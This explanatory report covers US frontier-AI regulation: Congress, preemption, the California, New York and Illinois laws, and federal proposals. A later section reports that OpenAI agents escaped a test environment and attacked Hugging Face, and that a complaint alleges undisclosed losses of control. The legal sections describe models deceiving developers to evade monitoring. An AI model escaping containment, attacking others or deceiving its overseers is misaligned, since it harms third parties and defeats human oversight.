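# Regulating generative AI and frontier developers in the United States: the politics, the law and the federal proposals

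## How AI rules are made in the United States

The United States regulates artificial intelligence through a mixture of older general laws, state statutes, presidential orders and agency programs. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general statute for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on those companies, President Donald Trump has tried to override state AI laws, and members of Congress have proposed rival federal plans. Much of the argument is over which of these bodies should make the rules, and that depends in part on what each can do.

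### Frontier models and their developers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. A developer trains a model on a very large body of examples, and the training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some generative models are small enough to run on a laptop. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and most bills identify them as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Many bills put heavier duties on "large" developers, which they define by a financial threshold.

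A 269-page draft bill that House members released in June 2026 would require very few developers to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times, in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), named them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026), published the same month, described a federal draft that did not directly cover most deployers, meaning businesses that build someone else's model into their own products or operations.

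Lawmakers single out frontier developers mainly because of what their models can do. Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November letter that experts see the short-term risk of a catastrophic incident growing as models become more capable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In AI bills, "catastrophic" usually means mass casualties or very large property damage from one event, though the thresholds vary.

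Regulating developers is also practical. A developer can check how a chatbot was trained and guard its weights against theft, but a hospital that uses the chatbot to summarize records cannot. A rule limited to a handful of very rich companies also spares thousands of small ones the cost of complying. Other lawmakers care more about who holds power. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants the public, not "a small handful of tech leaders," to decide how AI develops, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

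The computing threshold is only a rough measure of danger, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a model below the threshold may eventually do what only models above it could do when the bill was written. Systems far from the frontier also cause plenty of harm, including fake nude images and biased hiring.

### Who can make a rule, and who can enforce one

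Congress has the widest powers to make AI rules, but also the most points at which a proposal can fail. A bill goes first to the committee that covers its subject, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. This is why Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). AI also affects commerce, justice, defense and many other areas, so several committees can claim authority over parts of it. Hickenlooper has proposed a Senate select committee on AI to help the chamber keep pace with the technology. Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader, wants a joint committee of both chambers.

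A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Hickenlooper put their Senate total at up to 56 seats, which leaves them at least four votes short. The president can also veto a bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate is 67 votes if every senator votes, at least 11 more than the Democrats have. Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto favors light-touch regulation, the outcome preferred by the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank Londono was writing for.

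Bills often stall on their own, so sponsors try to attach them to larger ones. An unrelated provision added this way is called a rider. Sponsors favor the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators then merge the two chambers' texts and can add or drop a rider at that stage with little public debate. In November 2025, Republican leaders considered using the defense bill to pass a measure against state AI laws and were again looking for support for it (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

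The president can act faster, but within narrower limits. An executive order directs federal agencies on how to use the powers and money Congress has already given them. It can tell agencies which AI products to buy or which lawsuits to prepare, and Trump has used orders to direct federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. An order cannot impose a new duty on a private company unless a statute authorizes it, and it cannot repeal a state law. The next president can also cancel it immediately.

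Among federal agencies, the Department of Commerce matters most for frontier models because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Biden administration founded the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security risks and helping industry. No act of Congress created CAISI, and it began without the power to demand a model or stop a release. In September 2026, senators were debating a stronger role for the department. Reuters, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), reported a plan to let the commerce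 secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps a duty of care.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI developers without an AI statute because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests could face a deception case. The commission can demand documents, sue and bind a company to an order. It would find it much harder to use that law to require the tests in the first place.

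State legislatures have a general power to protect health and safety, so they do not need Congress's permission to regulate AI. State attorneys general enforce the laws the legislatures pass, including older consumer protection laws that resemble the FTC's, and several have sued AI companies under existing law. Courts hear claims from injured people, decide whether a federal law has displaced a state one, and strike down agency actions that go beyond the statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the exact wording of an AI bill matters more than it once would have.

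### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so when Congress acts within its powers, it can displace state rules on the same subject. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that it did so by implication, for instance because a company could not obey both laws at once.

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours, and one state already required a report within 24. If the federal rule is a ceiling, it overrides the state's rule, and developers everywhere have 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, states may be stricter, so the 24-hour rule still applies. A ceiling can also come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force. If that clause protects state laws on fraud and child safety, the 24-hour rule is still overridden,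 but a state ban on chatbots that pose as doctors to children remains in force.

Federal bills can be hard to interpret because their effect depends on how they describe the state laws they displace. A clause that displaces any state law "relating to" AI models covers many more laws than one that displaces only laws on incident reports. For example, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the House draft of June 2026 as preempting state AI laws, while Tech Times described it as freezing state laws on AI development. Those could be very different sets of laws, and if the draft became law, a court would have to decide from the text which ones it covered.

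Congress can also preempt state AI laws without setting a rule of its own. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing these laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal standard is in place by the end. The immediate effect on companies is the same as that of a very low federal ceiling, but states give up their laws with only the promise of a federal standard to replace them.

### Four questions for any proposal

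Every federal plan has to specify who is covered, what they must do, who enforces those requirements, and what happens to state law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which summarizes a selection of bills in Congress, illustrates how widely the answers differ.

Proposals differ in which companies they cover and what they require. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require age checks on AI chatbots, so it would cover many companies that have never trained a frontier model. A frontier bill with a computing threshold would not cover most of those companies. The lightest duties are public disclosures, such as publishing a frontier AI framework (a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk). Stricter duties include reporting incidents and submitting to audits, and the strictest is getting permission before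 release.

When a law leaves enforcement to one federal agency, enforcement depends on that agency's budget and on the president who appoints its leaders. A private right of action, which lets people sue for violations themselves, avoids that problem but leads to more litigation and less predictable results. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would create a private right of action and also allow enforcement by the FTC and the states.

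Some bills explicitly preempt state law, including the SOUL Act, which would give people exclusive rights over digital copies of their likeness. The four answers also affect each other. A company may accept stricter federal duties if they come with a ceiling, because it then has only one set of rules to follow. A legislator who distrusts the federal enforcer has good reason to insist on a floor, which lets states add stricter rules.

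### From the Senate forums to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress's first large effort on generative AI began in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Schumer, then Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject. He and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6. More than 60 senators attended the first, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023).

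The best public record of the Senate's AI Insight Forums is *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, by the journalist Miller (2023). Of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums, 13 came from labor unions. Most of the 21 guests at the ninth, on national security, came from technology and defense companies, and two civil society groups and one union also took part. At the eighth, Schumer asked each participant for a probability of doom from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

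The hosts then handed the subject back to the committees. They published a 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and made few calls for explicit guardrails, according to *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed.

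It is still disputed who was to blame. Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away from negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argue that secrecy contributed because the press and the public learned too little about the proposals to see a need for them. They had objected to the secrecy from the start. It may have hurt, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because bills introduced in the ordinary way have mostly stalled too. Most of those that Steptoe summarized in June 2026 had not advanced beyond introduction.

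While the forums were under way, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require a model to pass those tests. Later bills used the same computing threshold. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the testing office in the Commerce Department remained.

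Four months later Congress did pass a law on one use of generative AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made deepfakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces that duty. The House passed the bill, which dealt with conduct that almost nobody defends, by 409 votes to 2. The law adds obligations for the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not for the company whose model generated them.

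That was the only enacted law in Steptoe's tracker in June 2026. The list is selective, but nothing in the autumn's reporting suggests that it missed a frontier statute. By mid-September the two chambers had dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The same week, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that lawmakers had reached no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On November 20 Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the present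 Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

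## The case for state action: the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

While federal bills stalled, three states passed laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The case for these laws starts from the fact that Congress has not acted and people need protection in the meantime.

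Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California AI bill in September 2024, but he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He added that a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress."

Supporters also see the states as a place to try rules out. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as the "test bed" for governing frontier models. The state makes companies disclose information first, then uses what it learns to write better rules. A state can also correct a mistake in its next session, while a bad federal rule may last for years because changing it takes another act of Congress. But although a state can find out whether an audit is practical, it will learn much less about whether audits prevent catastrophes.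 The same few companies offer the same models everywhere, so nobody can usefully compare the rate of AI disasters in Illinois with the rate in Ohio.

State law also applied to AI companies before any frontier statute existed. According to the California Department of Justice, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two legal advisories in 2025 on how existing state law applies to AI. He also urged Congress not to limit the states' ability to protect residents from "emerging threats, artificially generated or otherwise." On this view, a federal law that blocked state rules could remove protections people already have.

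### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, went much further than any of the three laws that followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes it in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of his next bill. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity safeguards, make sure it could shut the whole system down, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm. The bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

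An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer's fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction.

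Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The bill's supporters thought waiting was riskier. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

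Newsom's objection to the computing threshold is reasonable, but a law can't use test results to decide which developers must test their models. Developers can work out their computing use in advance. The law Newsom signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which reported in June 2025. It advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other earlier technologies already pose. It also argued that AI developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so policy will be better if officials and outside experts can see that information. As a warning,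 it cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted the report's ideas on disclosure and incident reporting and left out the ban on dangerous releases. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

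### What SB 53 requires

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets two tiers of coverage. The basic duties apply to every frontier developer, defined by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by improving an older model. The second tier, large frontier developers, covers those that also had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies.

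Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

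A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

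The state does not set a level of safety that the framework must reach, so a developer could promise very little and still comply, although it would have to make that promise publicly.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the report, so the state cannot use it to delay a release. Because some dangers arise before release, large developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. These are due every three months by default.

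Under SB 53, developers of either size have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

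The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed.

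Only the attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties. Under the penalty section in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. That section does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

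SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This gives companies inside California the kind of uniformity that OpenAI and Google want from Congress. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### What New York and Illinois changed

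New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would soon amend it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version, which lowers the fines, on March 27, 2026. It closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

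The amended act still differs from SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can fill in details without a legislative vote. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the law's main definitions.

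Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. Lawmakers kept the requirement because specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Didech, a lawmaker quoted by Rewind 93.5. After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, legislators clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets, the Daily Herald reported. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according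 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois audits may be weaker than they sound. The state does not license the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out, and each developer hires its own. The auditors also check compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass without doing much.

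The three laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The table shows the main differences.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
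| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million | $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

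Since the same companies operate nationwide, they are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action. A large developer will probably follow the 72-hour deadline and prepare for the Illinois audit wherever it is based. There is a separate dispute over whether differences between state laws cost companies too much.

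### The first year under SB 53

There is little public evidence on how SB 53 is working, partly because the legislature made much of it secret. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start its yearly summaries of incidents until January 1, 2027, and those will combine the cases and remove the names. For now, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. Frameworks and transparency reports are easier to check because companies must post them online, but there seems to be no official count of them or assessment of their quality.

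There also appears to have been no case under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the dispute could become the first test of the law, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined for that alone. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance."

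A more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The coalition included Pennsylvania, which has no frontier law of its own.

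Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). He sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable." The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened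 its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Xinhua reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law predates SB 53 and bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua does not list SB 53 as a ground for the suit.

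SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may help explain the choice. Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, and accounts of the attack do not mention any deaths or injuries. To treat it as a reportable incident, the state might have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Even then, the two sides could argue over whether the evaluation was designed to provoke that behavior. SB 53 also provides only fines for breaches of its publishing and reporting duties, while in the new suit Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines he seeks under the older law are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

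The lawsuit supports the argument that state law can already apply to frontier developers, though a court still has to decide whether the claims succeed. It is weaker evidence for SB 53 itself, because developers may have had no duty to report most of the 80 incidents if those incidents caused no physical injury.

### Do the laws only write down what companies already did?

Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them. Brookings accepts that much of SB 53 "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow," and Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that it had already adopted most of its requirements. If these laws do nothing more, states have taken on the work of a regulator to obtain documents that were mostly public already.

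California's legislators answered this objection in the findings at the start of SB 53. They acknowledged the voluntary frameworks but said that not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, and a rival is about to release a better product. Without the law, the developer could skip the test without telling anyone. Under SB 53, it must either run the test or revise its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days, or it risks a fine. Its transparency report must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out.

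This approach addresses honesty well but safety less well, because the developer still decides what to promise. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, since breaches of vague commitments are harder to prove. The fines are a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

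Still, some of the duties go beyond the old voluntary practice. A company's own framework could not give its employees a right to sue over retaliation, and it did not let the state fine the company for breaking it. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside party to check whether the company followed its framework.

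## The case for one light national rule

California, New York and Illinois now regulate the same handful of frontier developers, and other states could join them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants Congress to replace such laws with one light national rule, as do the White House and much of the technology industry.

Supporters of a single national rule base their case partly on how companies sell AI. A developer offers one model to the whole country, so it will usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Legislators in Sacramento can then decide what people in Texas may use, although no Texan voted for them. Trump made a similar complaint in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), arguing that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's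 borders and intrude on interstate commerce.

Trump also argued that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. Reading a law and documenting compliance can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose each state's AI law cost a company $50,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. Fifty such laws would cost $2.5 million a year. That is a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, but 0.005 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. State laws meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from competitors.

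The start-up argument is weak against the three frontier laws, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with about $500 million or more in revenue. It is stronger against the law Trump used as his example, a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Such laws can apply to a small company that sells software for screening job applicants, and the company may have to follow a different law in each state where it has customers.

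Supporters of a national rule also worry about China. Trump described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. If American developers lose months to compliance, Chinese developers gain time to catch up, and foreign customers may build their businesses on Chinese models. A state legislature has little reason to consider this because it does not run foreign policy. But the size of the delay depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework should delay development little, while waiting for an official's approval could hold up a release. Chinese developers also face regulation, including a security assessment that many public chatbots must undergo.

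Few people in this camp say AI needs no law. Fraud committed with a chatbot is already illegal, and the agencies that oversee medicine or banking know those industries better than a new AI regulator would. Cruz points to the 1990s, when federal officials chose light regulation for the young internet and American companies came to dominate it. The comparison is useful for ordinary business uses of AI, but less so for catastrophic risk, because early websites could not help anyone make a biological weapon.

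### The moratorium, the sandbox and the defense bill

In May 2025, House Republicans made the first serious attempt to stop state AI laws by adding a ten-year moratorium to a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed 215 to 214. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. If the House text had become law that July, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their frontier laws until 2035.

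The sponsors chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But Senate rules require each provision of such a bill to have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. To get a share of $500 million in new funds for broadband and AI infrastructure, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. A state that turned down the money could have kept enforcing them, although critics feared that the wording also put older broadband grants at risk.

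Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the moratorium to five years and spared some laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought the exceptions were too weak, and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

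The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove it because by then the compromise had collapsed and he had nothing to gain from defending it. Still, its supporters could not find even 50 votes for blocking state laws while setting no federal standard to replace them.

Cruz's next bill, the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025, dealt with federal rules instead. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a federal regulation that stood in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the product's benefits and risks and how it planned to limit the risks. The office would pass the request to the agency that enforces the regulation, and the company could appeal to the office if the agency refused. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten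 years. The office would also recommend regulations for Congress to change permanently.

Suppose a federal rule required software that reads X-rays to undergo a form of testing designed for machines that never change after sale. Under the bill, a company that wanted to sell such software could ask to use another form of testing for two years. The bill would do much less for frontier developers, since hardly any federal regulations apply to them as developers. It would not displace state law, and Congress has not passed it.

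That November, Republican leaders returned to preemption and considered adding it to the defense bill, Quinlan reported. Trump publicly urged them to do so or to pass a separate bill. The leaders did not settle on a public text, so it is hard to say which state laws they would have displaced or what federal duties, if any, they would have offered in exchange. In early December, they dropped the idea for that year's defense bill because they lacked the votes. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts at least two failed attempts in Congress before Trump acted alone.

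### The executive order of December 11, 2025

In his December 11 order, Trump used lawsuits, federal money and agency rules to pressure the states. He presented these as temporary until Congress adopted a "minimally burdensome national standard."

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

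Trump gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider challenging. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could matter a great deal for the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure. A company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak, although a court might well treat a safety report as an ordinary business disclosure.

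The funding conditions start from the same list. The federal government's $42.45 billion broadband program, known as BEAD, pays states to connect homes that lack fast internet. Some money will be left over after the networks are paid for. Under the order, states with onerous AI laws would lose access to this remainder, called "non-deployment funds," as far as federal law allows. Trump also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state might have to avoid passing certain AI laws, or agree in writing not to enforce them while it receives the money. This resembles the bargain in Cruz's version of the moratorium, which the Senate had removed five months earlier. A state could argue in court that only Congress can impose such a condition.

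Two independent agencies also received instructions:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its 90-day deadline started only when the Commerce Department published the list.
- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The theory is that a company obeying such a state law would be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids.

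Neither step would settle much unless a court agreed. The FCC's authority comes from communications statutes, and judges would decide for themselves whether those statutes cover AI models. An FTC policy statement only gives the commission's reading of the law.

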